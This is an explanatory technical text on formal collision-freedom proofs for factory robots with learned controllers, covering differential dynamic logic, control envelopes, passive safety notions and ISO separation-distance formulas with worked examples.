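# Collision-freedom proofs for factory robots with learned components

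## Factory robots, learned controllers and the form of a safety proof

A collision-freedom proof is a mathematical argument that a robot, modelled together with its surroundings, never hits a person or equipment if its stated assumptions hold. Researchers have produced such proofs for the conventional control software of cars, trains, aircraft and wheeled robots. The proofs are harder to build and interpret when the robot has a learned component, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that steers the robot or finds people in a camera image.

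This section covers mobile robots, which carry goods across the floor of a factory or warehouse, and robot arms, which are usually fixed in place and pick, fit, weld or pack. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots, mostly arms, at work in 2025, and more than 600,000 new installations that year (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). It put sales of transport and logistics robots in the same year at 117,500 (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). For a proof, the main difference between the two kinds is geometric, because a mobile robot moves over a flat floor as a single body, while every link of an arm sweeps its own path through space.

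Either machine can use learning for control, with a network choosing the motion. BMW and the Swiss start-up mimic robotics, for example, trained a model on industrial video and about two hours of guided demonstrations, then had an arm lift soft foam covers out of a bin and set them in a row. The arm completed the final stage in 31 of 40 trials, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026). The warehouse-robot company Nomagic already runs a vision-language-action model (a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements) at live customer sites. According to the company, as reported in Constantin's *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (2026), the model halved the number of times a person had to step in because of the robot. Both figures measure how well the robot does its job, not how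 close the arm came to a person.

Robots can also use learning for perception, with a network estimating the positions of objects from sensor data. Some use it for both perception and control. *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) describes an arm that follows a classical controller in normal operation while a learned module maps the occupied space around it and estimates the risk of a future collision. When the estimated risk passes a threshold, a second learned network takes over and steers the arm away, issuing 50 commands per second. A learned controller can choose a bad motion even when its information is correct, whereas a learned detector can cause errors in otherwise flawless software by giving it a wrong position.

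### What testing leaves open

Running such a robot many times and counting collisions can only give a statistical limit on how often it collides. If it completes 1,000 independent runs without a collision, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it collides in fewer than about 0.3% of runs. A robot that makes 1,000 runs a day could be just under that limit and still collide almost three times a day. The limit also applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the test situations. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, concluded that testing and simulation alone are not enough to ensure that autonomous robots behave correctly, or to certify them.

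Untested cases between test points are more worrying when the controller is a neural network. An engineer can read a hand-written braking rule and reason about the cases nobody tried, but a trained network offers little to read. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists two further weaknesses: such networks generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data, and small, deliberately chosen changes to their input can make them produce wrong outputs.

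Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) show in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* that a learned controller with a clean test record can still be unsafe. Their experiment used a simulated highway, but a goods-carrying robot in an aisle also has to follow the vehicle ahead without hitting it. They trained a network in the simulator's standard traffic, where the car in front rarely brakes hard. They then made the front car brake in an emergency and gave the network's car the weakest brakes the specification allowed. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although every run began in a state from which braking would have prevented the crash.

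A better test could have caught that, and the second network got better training. During training, a car in the simulation had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in every control round, and most runs began from states in which a collision was still avoidable. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with braking traffic. Prebet and colleagues then analysed the whole input space with a verification tool, which took 1.9 hours and returned 11,059 regions of inputs where the network's action broke the safety condition. Breaking the condition does not always lead to a crash, so they started simulations from a representative point of each region. These simulations produced 4,852 crashes in standard traffic and 8,713 with braking traffic.

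Falsification, which falls between testing and proof, uses a search program to look for an input that makes the robot fail. It is good at finding bugs, but as Manganaris and colleagues point out, a search that finds no failure doesn't guarantee that none exists. A proof covers every run of a model, including runs nobody thought to try. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) write in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that formal verification either finds the bugs in the model or shows that it has none, but cannot establish that the model is realistic. Tests on a real robot do provide evidence about whether the model is realistic, which is why Mitsch and colleagues regard testing and verification as complementary.

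### Hybrid systems and hybrid programs

A proof about every run of a robot needs a description of every run, covering both the software's decisions and the machine's motion. The software decides at separate moments whether to brake, turn or speed up, and the machine moves continuously between those moments. *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements* (Platzer, 2025) calls a system with this mixture a hybrid system. The description needs both parts because the distance the robot travels depends on what the software decides and how the machine then moves.

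The smallest useful example is a cart in front of a wall, adapted from the one Prebet and colleagues use to introduce their method. The cart is at distance p from the wall. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and with immediate effect, where a positive v moves the cart away from the wall and a negative v moves it towards the wall. The controller makes a new decision at least once every T seconds, and T is called the control cycle.

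Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for stating and proving what holds after every run of a hybrid system. It describes the system as a hybrid program, written in a small programming language with these building blocks:

| Building block | Effect | Use in the cart example |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment, `x := e` | gives x the value of e | `t := 0` restarts the clock |
| Arbitrary choice, `x := *` | gives x any real number | `v := *` picks any velocity |
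| Test, `?F` | lets the run continue only if F is true | `?(p + T·v > 0)` |
| Differential equation, `x' = e & F` | changes x continuously at rate e, for any length of time during which F stays true | `p' = v, t' = 1 & t ≤ T` |
| Sequence, `a ; b` | runs a, then b | control, then motion |
| Loop, `(a)*` | repeats a any number of times, including zero | one control cycle after another |

There is also an operator for choosing between two programs, `a ∪ b`, which suits an obstacle that may or may not slow down.

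Arbitrary choice looks odd in a description of a safety-critical machine, but it does most of the work. It can stand for things nobody knows, such as what another vehicle will do next. It can also stand for the robot's own software. The cart's controller is

`v := * ; ?(p + T·v > 0)`

which means: take any velocity at all, provided that holding it for a full T seconds would still leave the cart short of the wall. With p = 0.5 m and T = 0.1 s, the test becomes 0.5 + 0.1·v > 0, so any approach speed below 5 m/s passes.

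Such a description is called a control envelope. It includes every command that is safe in a given state and leaves the choice among them to the controller, which can be learned. The envelope does not specify how v is chosen, so a single proof covers a hand-written rule, a neural network and the same network after retraining, as long as their commands stay inside the envelope. Mitsch and colleagues note that a later change, such as a better sensor or a faster algorithm, does not necessarily require a new proof.

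The hybrid program has no error branch, so a run that fails a test drops out of consideration. An envelope that ruled out every command would therefore leave no runs and would count as safe. The cart's envelope avoids this problem because v = 0 passes the test whenever p is positive.

The motion half of the program is

`t := 0 ; {p' = v, t' = 1 & t ≤ T}`

The clock t starts at zero and the position changes at rate v. The condition t ≤ T ends the motion after at most T seconds so that the controller can run again. Motion may also end sooner, so the model covers controllers that run at irregular intervals as well as fixed ones. An upper limit is necessary because without one, as Mitsch and colleagues observe, the controller might never run again. At an approach speed of 4.9 m/s, the cart covers 0.49 m in 0.1 s and stops short of the wall. A controller that needed 0.12 s would let it travel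 0.588 m.

### The claim and its proof

In dL, the standard safety claim has the form

`initial conditions → [(control ; motion)*] no collision`

The square brackets mean "after every run of this program", and the arrow means "if the left side holds, so does the right". In words: if the initial conditions hold, then after any number of rounds of control and motion there is no collision. For the cart:

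`T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(v := * ; ?(p + T·v > 0) ; t := 0 ; {p' = v, t' = 1 & t ≤ T})*] p > 0`

The loop can stop after any round and the motion can stop at any instant, so each moment of the cart's journey is the end of some run. A claim that holds "after every run" therefore also rules out collisions during a run. It does not show that the cart is useful, since a cart that never moves satisfies it. dL has a separate form of statement, written with angle brackets, for showing that some run reaches a goal.

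Nobody can check infinitely many rounds one by one. The proof uses an invariant instead, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so that it holds for ever. Here the invariant is T > 0 ∧ p > 0. The first part is trivial, since nothing in the program changes T. The second part takes a short induction:

1. At the start p is positive, because the initial conditions require it.
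2. Suppose p is positive when a cycle begins. The controller picks some v that passes the test p + T·v > 0. After t seconds, with t between 0 and T, the cart is at p + t·v. If v is zero or points away from the wall, this is at least p and so is positive. If v points towards the wall, the cart is closest at the end of the cycle, so p + t·v is at least p + T·v, which the test has already shown to be positive.
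3. The cycle therefore ends with p positive, and that is all the next cycle needs in order to begin.

So an argument about one tenth of a second extends to a whole shift, or to ten years. Methods that compute where a system can go within a fixed period don't by themselves guarantee safety for unlimited time, and Prebet and colleagues count that guarantee as one of dL's main advantages over many of them.

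KeYmaera X, the proof tool for dL, carries out the same argument using fixed rules. One rule splits a sequence into its parts. Another replaces the differential equation with its solution, p + t·v, for every permitted t. This leaves a statement in real arithmetic: if p > 0, p + T·v > 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ T, then p + t·v > 0. An algorithm can decide statements of this type. Many differential equations have no closed-form solution. Platzer describes further rules for these, which establish an invariant from the rates of change alone.

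Because p, v and T remain symbols throughout, the result holds for every starting distance and every control cycle length. For example, suppose the cart approaches the wall at 4.9 m/s from half a metre away. After 0.1 s it is 1 cm from the wall, and the test now allows only approach speeds below 0.1 m/s. The cart can keep moving closer indefinitely without ever reaching the wall.

No real cart could do this, because slowing from 4.9 m/s to almost nothing in an instant would take unlimited braking force. A real robot needs distance to brake, and the safety test has to include that distance. The wall is also fixed, whereas a person can walk towards the cart during the same tenth of a second and use up part of the gap that the test counted as free. Finally, the example treats p as known exactly. If the sensor reads 0.50 m when the true distance is 0.45 m, a command of 4.9 m/s passes the test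 and drives the cart into the wall.

### What the proof rests on

Filling in these omissions makes the formulas longer but does not change the form of the claim, which still depends on three things that must come from outside the logic.

One is the model of motion, which for the cart is the equation p' = v. If the wheels slip, the cart may hit the wall even though the theorem is true. Modellers usually allow for such errors by making cautious assumptions. Mitsch and colleagues, for example, underestimate what their robot can do and overestimate what obstacles can do. A simulator is also a model, and it can be less accurate than the one used in the proof. In a small share of the crashes that Prebet and colleagues found, the car hit the one in front even when it braked at once, which their proof had ruled out. The cause was the simulator's coarse time steps, and those crashes disappeared with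 finer steps.

The proofs also depend on assumptions about the surroundings. The cart proof assumes that the wall does not move. The highway proof allows the other car to accelerate or brake in any way within fixed physical limits, and its initial conditions exclude states in which a crash is already unavoidable. On a factory floor, the corresponding limits concern people, for instance how fast they can walk, and a proof cannot guarantee that people will stay within them.

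The last is the link between the model and the software that runs. The cart's proof covers only commands inside the envelope, but a network on the real machine may well output an approach speed of 6 m/s. Engineers can check every command as it is issued, using a formula derived from the envelope (a controller monitor), or try to prove beforehand that the network never leaves the envelope. In both cases, a command must also do what the model assumes. Prebet and colleagues found that the brake command did not do this for the driving agents supplied with their case study. In the written specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator configuration those agents used, "brake" lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car driving at speed 10 with a target of 20 received a new target of 15 and accelerated. The proof of the specification therefore did not apply to those agents,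 and the researchers had to train new networks whose brake command slows the car.

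## What counts as a collision and what is assumed about people

The cart's safety condition, p > 0, was simple because the cart's only obstacle was a wall. On a shared factory floor, no controller can keep a robot's distance to everything above zero, since a forklift driver can reverse into a stationary robot. A proof must therefore establish a narrower claim. Mitsch and colleagues prove four such claims for a wheeled robot that drives forward along curves. The claims differ in which collisions they rule out and what they assume about everyone else on the floor.

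In the table, d is the distance between the robot and any obstacle (a person, a vehicle or a fixed object), s is the robot's speed, and V is the maximum speed of an obstacle.

| Notion | What holds after every run | What the proof assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | `d > 0` | They never move |
| Passive safety | if `s ≠ 0`, then `d > 0` | Top speed V |
| Passive friendly safety | if `s ≠ 0`, then `d > V²/(2b_o) + τV`, which leaves an obstacle room to stop | Top speed V, braking of at least b_o, reaction time of at most τ |
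| Passive orientation safety | if `s ≠ 0`, then `d > 0`, except for obstacles that were out of view when the robot chose its path, provided the robot has stayed inside the area it could see | Top speed V; anyone out of view keeps clear |

Static safety suits an area that people cannot enter. A pallet carrier must not hit a rack or the corner of a pallet left in the aisle, but it may stop a centimetre short of either. If a worker walks across the aisle, the theorem is still true but no longer applies, because its model assumes that only the robot moves.

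Passive safety allows collisions only while the robot is at rest. A carrier that touches a worker's leg at 0.1 m/s violates it, even if the worker stepped towards the carrier, but a forklift that runs into a stopped carrier does not. Mitsch and colleagues point out that there would be no collisions if every robot and obstacle followed this rule, since something has to be moving for a collision to happen. People don't follow it, so for them passive safety only ensures that the robot adds no speed of its own to the impact.

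Passive safety allows the robot to stop anywhere, even where someone cannot avoid hitting it. If a carrier brakes to a halt across the exit of a loading bay just as a forklift comes out two metres away at V = 3 m/s, the driver cannot stop in time, but passive safety holds because the carrier is at rest when the forklift hits it. Passive friendly safety rules this out by requiring the robot to leave the other party enough distance to react, τV, and then to brake, V²/(2b_o). Assuming a reaction time τ of one second and a braking rate b_o of 2 m/s², the forklift needs 3 + 2.25 = 5.25 m. If the driver has eight metres but hits the carrier while looking at a phone, passive friendly safety still holds, because the carrier left enough room.

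The extra promise requires a second proof. Mitsch and colleagues use square brackets to show that a moving robot always leaves the required room, and angle brackets to show that the obstacle then has at least one way to stop without touching the robot. An obstacle that can stop instantly can avoid any collision, so a proof about it would reveal little about real vehicles. For the angle-bracket proof they therefore had to limit the obstacle's braking, and they fixed its direction so that safety would not depend on a driver swerving.

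A robot that halts across an emergency exit and stays there satisfies all four notions, as long as the people heading for the exit have room to stop. A blocked escape route is a hazard but not a collision, so the specification needs a separate rule against it.

Passive orientation safety is for robots that cannot sense in every direction. Passive safety requires a robot to stop when someone is close behind it, even if driving on would widen the gap, and a robot with a single forward-facing scanner cannot check what is behind it. If a forklift catches up with a moving carrier and hits it from behind, the carrier has not violated passive orientation safety. The carrier does violate it by hitting a worker in view ahead, or by taking a bend too fast to stop within the floor area it saw when it chose the bend. Mitsch and colleagues recommend passive orientation safety for structured spaces such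 as road lanes, where others can easily tell where the robot is going and what it can see. They suggest that passive safety may be better among walking pedestrians. By that reasoning, a marked vehicle lane in a warehouse could use passive orientation safety, but an assembly area where people cross in all directions needs the stricter passive safety and sensors on every side.

### Why a proof needs a top speed for people

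Every notion that allows for moving obstacles includes a top speed V, and no proof about a robot among people can do without one. A robot travelling at speed s with braking b needs s/b seconds to stop. In that time it covers s²/(2b), while a person walking straight at it covers V·s/b. The invariant in the passive-safety proof is therefore

`s ≠ 0 → d > s²/(2b) + V·s/b`

A robot that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 0.4 s and 0.2 m to stop. Someone ten metres away would have to run at 24.5 m/s to cover the remaining 9.8 m and reach the robot before it stops. Nobody can run that fast, but a proof must still allow for it unless an assumption rules it out. For any distance and any robot speed above zero, some human speed is high enough to cause a collision. Without a limit on V, a robot can be proved passively safe only if it never moves.

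Beyond that limit, Mitsch and colleagues assume very little. An obstacle in their model can reverse direction instantly, and in one version it can do so any number of times between two of the robot's decisions. Another version gives each obstacle its own top speed, so a proof can use one value for pedestrians and a higher one for forklifts. The modeller does not have to predict where people are going or whether they have noticed the robot.

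This caution means the robot must move more slowly. Mitsch and colleagues give an example with acceleration and braking of 1 m/s² and a control cycle of 0.05 s. With 1.25 m of free space, the robot may travel at 1.48 m/s if obstacles stand still, but only at 0.77 m/s if they can move at 1 m/s. Putting a human speed of 1.6 m/s into the same formula lowers the limit to 0.55 m/s.

That figure, 1.6 m/s or 5.8 km/h, is the customary value for a walking person. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) takes it as the default from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work close to people. Fixed approach speeds are older than such robots, though. Engineers already needed them to decide how far from a dangerous machine to mount a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when someone interrupts it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2002), a standard from the International Organization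 for Standardization that builds on a European one of 1998, sets the distance by the formula

`S = K × T + C`

K is the approach speed of the body or a part of it, and T is the time from detection until the machine is safe. C allows for how far a person can reach in before the device reacts. The data behind K come from industrial experience and represent population groups likely to be found in Europe. The standard uses adult speeds for children until data specific to children become available.

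### The protective separation distance

A light curtain guards a danger zone that stays in one place. A robot that works next to people carries its danger zone around with it, so the distance has to include the robot's own motion. Speed and separation monitoring is the protective method that makes this calculation while the robot runs: the robot slows or stops so that a person cannot reach it while it moves. (The main alternative, power and force limiting, allows contact and limits how hard it may be.) The central quantity is the protective separation distance S_p, the shortest distance allowed between any person and any moving, hazardous part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* gives the ISO/TS 15066 formula as

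`S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r`

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers while it reacts, before braking begins.
- S_s is the robot's braking distance.
- C is the intrusion distance, as in the light-curtain formula.
- Z_d is the possible error in the measured position of the person.
- Z_r is the possible error in the robot's own position.

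*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) uses a more compact version with a single margin C for uncertainty:

`S_p = V·(T_r + s/b) + s·T_r + s²/(2b) + C`

Here s is the robot's speed towards the person and T_r is its reaction time. The person walks for the whole time the robot takes to react and stop, T_r + s/b, so the first term is the K × T of the light-curtain formula.

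Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, ran an industrial arm with a human speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 s, braking of 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 m. These values give the following distances:

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks, `V·(T_r + s/b)` | 1.6 × 0.55 = 0.88 m | 1.6 × 0.35 = 0.56 m |
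| Robot reacts, `s·T_r` | 0.15 m | 0.075 m |
| Robot brakes, `s²/(2b)` | 0.20 m | 0.05 m |
| Margin, `C` | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Total | 1.48 m | 0.935 m |

The person's walking accounts for about 60% of the total at both speeds, so the result depends more on the assumed human speed than on anything about the robot. Halving the robot's speed shortens the distance by 0.55 m, but even a robot that barely moves needs 0.49 m, because the person can walk 0.24 m during the reaction time and the margin stays the same. Reducing the distance further requires quicker reactions or better sensing. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that let an arm keep working with a person about 0.2 m away, as long as a sensor continuously measures the person's pose.

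For a robot that does not speed up during the control cycle, the compact formula matches the distance that Mitsch and colleagues derived for passive safety, apart from the margin. Their general condition has extra terms for a robot that does speed up. So a robot that respects the separation distance is passively safe if the assumptions hold, but like any passively safe robot, it may stop in a bad place, and people may walk into it once it has stopped. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, moved the formulas from the technical specification into a normative annex.

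### People who run or lunge

Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s towards a worker 1.48 m away, and the worker starts running towards it at 3 m/s, a jogging pace. They meet after 0.39 s. By then the robot has been braking for about a quarter of a second but is still moving at 0.4 m/s, so passive safety fails even though the robot complied with the formula. It would have needed a separation distance of 2.25 m to stop in time.

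The 0.25 m margin gives some protection against fast walkers. If sensor errors and outstretched arms use up none of it, the robot stops in time for anyone approaching at up to about 2.05 m/s. But the margin is meant to cover those errors and arms, so a designer can't rely on the same distance for fast walkers too.

A lunge is harder to handle than a run because the hand arrives before the body. A worker standing still 1.5 m away can throw out an arm to catch a falling part, and a sensor that follows the torso will barely register a change. If the hand moves at 2 m/s, the formula requires a distance of 1.70 m, measured from the hand. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of the light-curtain standard, therefore has separate values for walking and for upper-limb movements. It covers only people aged 14 and over and does not cover running, jumping or falling, so a proof that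 takes its value of V from the standard does not cover someone who trips near the robot.

### Is 1.6 m/s a good assumption?

Defenders of fixed approach speeds appeal to experience. ISO (2010) described its values for walking and upper-limb movement as "time tested and proven in practical experience", and the 2024 edition repeats the phrase. Plants have positioned safeguards by such rules for decades, and a badly wrong value would probably have shown up in accident reports. But this record is evidence that the whole arrangement works, including the guards, the training and the fact that most people don't run at machinery. A proof treats the value as a limit that nobody exceeds. The 2024 edition itself notes that other types of approach can be faster or slower than its values, so a limit of 1.6 m/s is false as a premise about everyone on the floor, and the theorem covers only approaches at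 or below that speed.

The proof depends on the fastest approaches, of hands as well as bodies, measured towards the robot over the half second or so it needs to stop, so average walking speeds are not enough to set V. Mitsch and colleagues suggest setting V at the two-sigma limit of the measured speed distribution, which turns the guarantee into a probability of safety. If the distribution is normal, about one approach in 44 would exceed a limit two standard deviations above the mean. At a station that people approach 1,000 times a day, the proof would not cover about 23 of those approaches. Most of them would still end harmlessly, because a collision also requires the robot to be moving at the shortest allowed distance at that moment.

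Parma and colleagues criticise the fixed speed for the opposite reason. The classical rule assumes that the person walks towards the robot at constant speed until it stops, which they argue causes needless halts. If the formula used a measured speed of zero for a worker who is standing still, the distance at a robot speed of 1 m/s would fall from 1.48 m to 0.60 m. But the worker could start walking during the 0.55 s that the robot needs to stop. Parma and colleagues therefore include the person's measured acceleration, assume that it stays constant while the robot brakes, and rely on the margin C to cover the error. The assumption of constant acceleration can still fail if the person suddenly changes their mind.

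The two criticisms are compatible. At any given moment, most people near a robot are moving towards it at less than 1.6 m/s, but some occasionally move faster. Assuming 1.6 m/s therefore makes the robot stop too often for the production manager, while only the occasional faster approach matters for the proof.

A robot can at least detect when the assumption fails. The run-time monitor that Mitsch and colleagues derive from their passive-safety model checks that the measured speed of an obstacle does not exceed V. In the example of the runner, however, an alarm at 1.48 m comes too late. Even with a perfectly accurate sensor, the robot would have to detect the runner at 2 m to be at rest on contact.

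### People the sensors cannot see

A worker who steps out from behind a rack can invalidate a collision-freedom proof even while moving below the maximum speed assumed for people, because at the end of a rack the worker may first come into view only half a metre away. Whoever writes the model decides how the proof treats such a person.

One option is to exclude hidden people from the guarantee, as passive orientation safety does. Each time the robot chooses a new path, the model arbitrarily labels the obstacle as visible or invisible, and the distance condition applies only if it is visible. The theorem therefore still holds if a moving robot hits a worker who was behind a rack when the robot chose its path. Mitsch and colleagues make the obstacle responsible for avoiding that collision until it comes into view. This is reasonable for a trained forklift driver who knows the robot's lane,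 but much less so for a visitor.

The robot must still be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see. Mitsch and colleagues explain that an obstacle might be on its path just outside that area, and braking once the obstacle appears could be too late. The condition for this includes the robot's own stopping distance but no term in V, so it is enough for a pallet or a person standing still beyond the edge, but not for someone walking out. The edge in the model is the angular limit of the sensor's field of view, so the modeller has to add separately any areas within that field that are hidden behind objects such as racks.

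The cautious alternative is to assume that a worker is behind every edge that hides part of the floor, ready to walk out at 1.6 m/s. The robot then keeps its separation distance from the edge itself. Solving the compact formula for s with the same constants gives the maximum speed at which a robot may approach a blind corner. This is 0.56 m/s at one metre from the corner and 0.01 m/s at half a metre, where the robot in practice has to stop. Driving down an aisle with a rack end every few metres would therefore be very slow.

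Changing the building is often the better solution. A sensor above the aisle can remove the blind spot, so the proof no longer has to assume that a worker is hidden there. A rail at the end of the rack can make people walk further in plain view before they reach the robot's lane. *Safety of machinery* calls a route around such a barrier an indirect approach, and its 2024 edition adds a distance calculation for mobile machines when people's direction of approach is unknown. If a rail lengthens the worker's visible route to the robot from half a metre to one metre, the permitted speed rises from 0.01 m/s to 0.56 m/s with no change to the robot's software, but the proof then depends on the rail staying in place.

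## Proving a mobile robot safe from its equations of motion

The passive-safety proof by Mitsch and colleagues follows the same plan as the cart proof, but their robot steers, gains speed gradually, needs room to brake and shares the floor with people.

The model treats the robot as a point on a flat floor and enlarges every obstacle by the robot's shape to make up for it. The robot drives forward along circular arcs, and an arc with a very large radius stands in for a straight line. Five quantities describe what the robot and the people around it can do:

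| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | current speed of the robot | 1 m/s |
| A | maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| b | braking the robot can always achieve | 2 m/s² |
| ε | control cycle (T in the cart example) | 0.1 s |
| V | top speed of any obstacle | 1.6 m/s |

All the parameters stay symbolic, as in the cart proof, with b and ε positive and the others nonnegative. The control cycle ε must include sensor delay, computing time, and motor and brake delay.

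In each cycle the obstacle makes a choice, the robot makes a choice, and then both move. The obstacle may pick any direction and any speed up to V. The robot has three options, shown here in slightly shortened form:

`a := −b  ∪  (?s = 0 ; a := 0 ; ω := 0)  ∪  (a := A ; ω := * ; r := * ; o := * ; ?(r·ω = s ∧ safe))`

The robot may always brake on its current arc. If it is at rest, it may stay there. It may also accelerate on a new arc with turning rate ω and radius r if the arc fits the robot's current speed and the formula `safe` is true. The assignment `o := *` picks the position of an arbitrary obstacle, so `safe` has to hold for every obstacle.

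The motion of the robot is

`x' = s·h₁, y' = s·h₂, s' = a, h₁' = −ω·h₂, h₂' = ω·h₁, ω' = a/r, t' = 1 & s ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε`

Here (x, y) is the robot's position and (h₁, h₂) is its heading, a vector of length 1. The condition s ≥ 0 means that braking stops the robot without making it reverse. The values of h₁ and h₂ are the cosine and sine of the heading angle, but the model describes them with differential equations because no algorithm can decide arithmetic involving those functions in general.

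### When the robot may accelerate

The formula `safe` has to guarantee that the robot can still brake in time after it has accelerated for a whole cycle. During that cycle the robot covers ε·s + A·ε²/2 and a person walking towards it covers ε·V. The robot's speed rises to s + A·ε. Braking from that speed takes (s + A·ε)²/(2b) of floor, and the person walks another V·(s + A·ε)/b in the meantime. Adding up these distances and rearranging gives the condition

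`d > s²/(2b) + V·s/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(s + V))`

With the example values, its parts are:

| Part | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| `s²/(2b)` | the robot brakes from its current speed | 0.25 m |
| `V·s/b` | the person walks while it does so | 0.80 m |
| `A·ε²/2 + ε·(s + V)` | both move closer during the cycle of acceleration | 0.265 m |
| `(A/b)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(s + V))` | braking takes longer because the robot has gained speed | 0.1325 m |
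| Total | | 1.4475 m, or about 1.45 m |

Suppose the gap is just above 1.4475 m and the robot accelerates. After 0.1 s it is travelling at 1.1 m/s and the gap has shrunk to just over 1.1825 m. The robot now has to brake, which takes 0.55 s. In that time it covers 0.3025 m and the person covers 0.88 m, a total of 1.1825 m. The robot stops just before the person reaches it, so the condition has no slack for a head-on approach.

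A slow controller increases the required distance. If a large neural network takes 0.5 s for each decision, and nothing faster can apply the brakes in between, the distance rises from 1.45 m to 3.19 m.

The reaction time is also easy to overlook. Mitsch and colleagues modelled their controller on the dynamic window algorithm, a well-known navigation method from 1997. It allows any speed from which the robot can stop before the nearest obstacle, but its original rule assumes that the robot reacts instantly. For a stationary obstacle and a speed of 1 m/s, that rule requires 0.25 m of clearance in the example, while the condition that Mitsch and colleagues proved requires 0.41 m.

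To simplify the arithmetic, Mitsch and colleagues define the distance d in the acceleration test as the larger of the gaps along two fixed axes of the floor. The straight-line distance is never shorter than this, so using d is safe, but it makes the robot more cautious in some directions. A worker 1.9 m away on an exact diagonal is only 1.34 m away along each axis, so the robot may not accelerate. It would need a straight-line distance of 2.05 m in that direction.

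The basic model is also crude because it allows a moving robot only full acceleration or full braking. A further theorem lets the robot choose any acceleration a between −b and A, and in most cases the condition stays the same except that a replaces A. At 1 m/s, the robot then needs 1.31 m to hold its speed and 1.18 m to brake gently at 1 m/s², so it can slow down gradually as someone approaches. If the chosen braking would stop the robot before the end of the cycle, a separate formula applies, because under the general one the robot would drive backwards for the remaining time.

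### How the proof goes

The loop invariant is the braking condition already given for passive safety:

`s ≠ 0 → d > s²/(2b) + V·s/b`

At 1 m/s it requires 1.05 m, less than the 1.45 m for accelerating. The robot uses up the difference during the cycle in which it accelerates. The proof has to establish three claims about the invariant:

1. It holds at the start. The robot starts at rest, so there is nothing to show.
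2. One cycle preserves it, whichever option the robot chooses.
3. It implies passive safety. If the robot is moving, the right-hand side is positive, so d is positive too.

Proving the second claim takes almost all the work, and KeYmaera X splits it into one case for each option. If the robot stays at rest, s stays at zero and the invariant remains true.

If the robot brakes for t seconds, its speed falls to s − b·t and the required distance falls by s·t − b·t²/2 + V·t. The first two terms are the distance the robot has covered, and the last is the most the obstacle can have covered, so the gap shrinks by no more than the required distance does. In the example, 0.1 s of braking reduces the required distance by 0.25 m, from 1.05 m to 0.80 m. The robot has moved 0.09 m and the person at most 0.16 m, so the gap has also shrunk by at most 0.25 m. Braking therefore preserves the invariant without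 any test, so the model can always allow it.

If the robot accelerates, the formula `safe` guarantees enough distance for a full cycle. Accelerating for less time uses less of that distance, so the invariant also holds if the cycle ends early.

These calculations describe a robot and a person heading straight for each other. The robot in the model can follow any arc, so the proof has to show that no arc is worse than this head-on case. Solving explicitly for the robot's position would bring back the sines and cosines that the model avoids, so Mitsch and colleagues use differential invariants. These are conditions that are true when the motion begins and that the rates of change in the differential equations cannot make false.

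The simplest useful one says that the heading keeps its length, `h₁² + h₂² = 1`. The rate of change of the left side is

`2·h₁·(−ω·h₂) + 2·h₂·(ω·h₁) = 0`

so the length stays at 1 however the robot turns. Once KeYmaera X has proved this, it can use the fact in later steps, a technique called a differential cut. The next differential invariants limit how far the robot can get from its position (x₀, y₀) at the start of the cycle:

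`−t·(s − a·t/2) ≤ x − x₀ ≤ t·(s − a·t/2)`

and likewise for y. The expression t·(s − a·t/2) is the distance driven so far, and it grows at rate s. The coordinate x changes at rate s·h₁, which cannot exceed s because h₁ lies between −1 and 1. So x can never overtake its limit. A similar pair of inequalities keeps the obstacle within t·V of its earlier position along each axis.

The robot and the obstacle are thus each somewhere inside a square. If the gap between them along one axis was large enough at the start of the cycle, it stays large enough wherever they are within their squares. The proof therefore doesn't depend on where the robot is on its arc. This is also why the proof uses distance along the axes.

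The square can be much larger than necessary when the robot turns tightly. Mitsch and colleagues give the extreme example of a robot that drives at 4 m/s for one second around a circle 2 m in circumference. It completes two laps and never gets more than 0.64 m from where it started, but the condition allows 4 m for its movement. They proved an alternative condition for such cases, which compares the obstacle's distance from the circle with how far the obstacle can move before the robot stops.

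### Human insight and automatic steps

After these steps, only statements about real numbers remain. For the braking case, the main one says that if

`d₀ > s²/(2b) + V·s/b` and `d ≥ d₀ − (s·t − b·t²/2) − V·t`

then d exceeds the distance needed at the new speed s − b·t. KeYmaera X passes such statements to external programs that use quantifier elimination, an algorithm that can decide any statement built from real variables, addition, multiplication and comparisons. It always gives an answer in principle, but the answer may take far too long. Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer (2014), in *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems*, explain that the worst-case cost grows doubly exponentially and that models with tens or even hundreds of real variables are not uncommon. People often have to simplify the statements first, for example by hiding facts that a step does not need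 or by replacing a long expression with a single variable.

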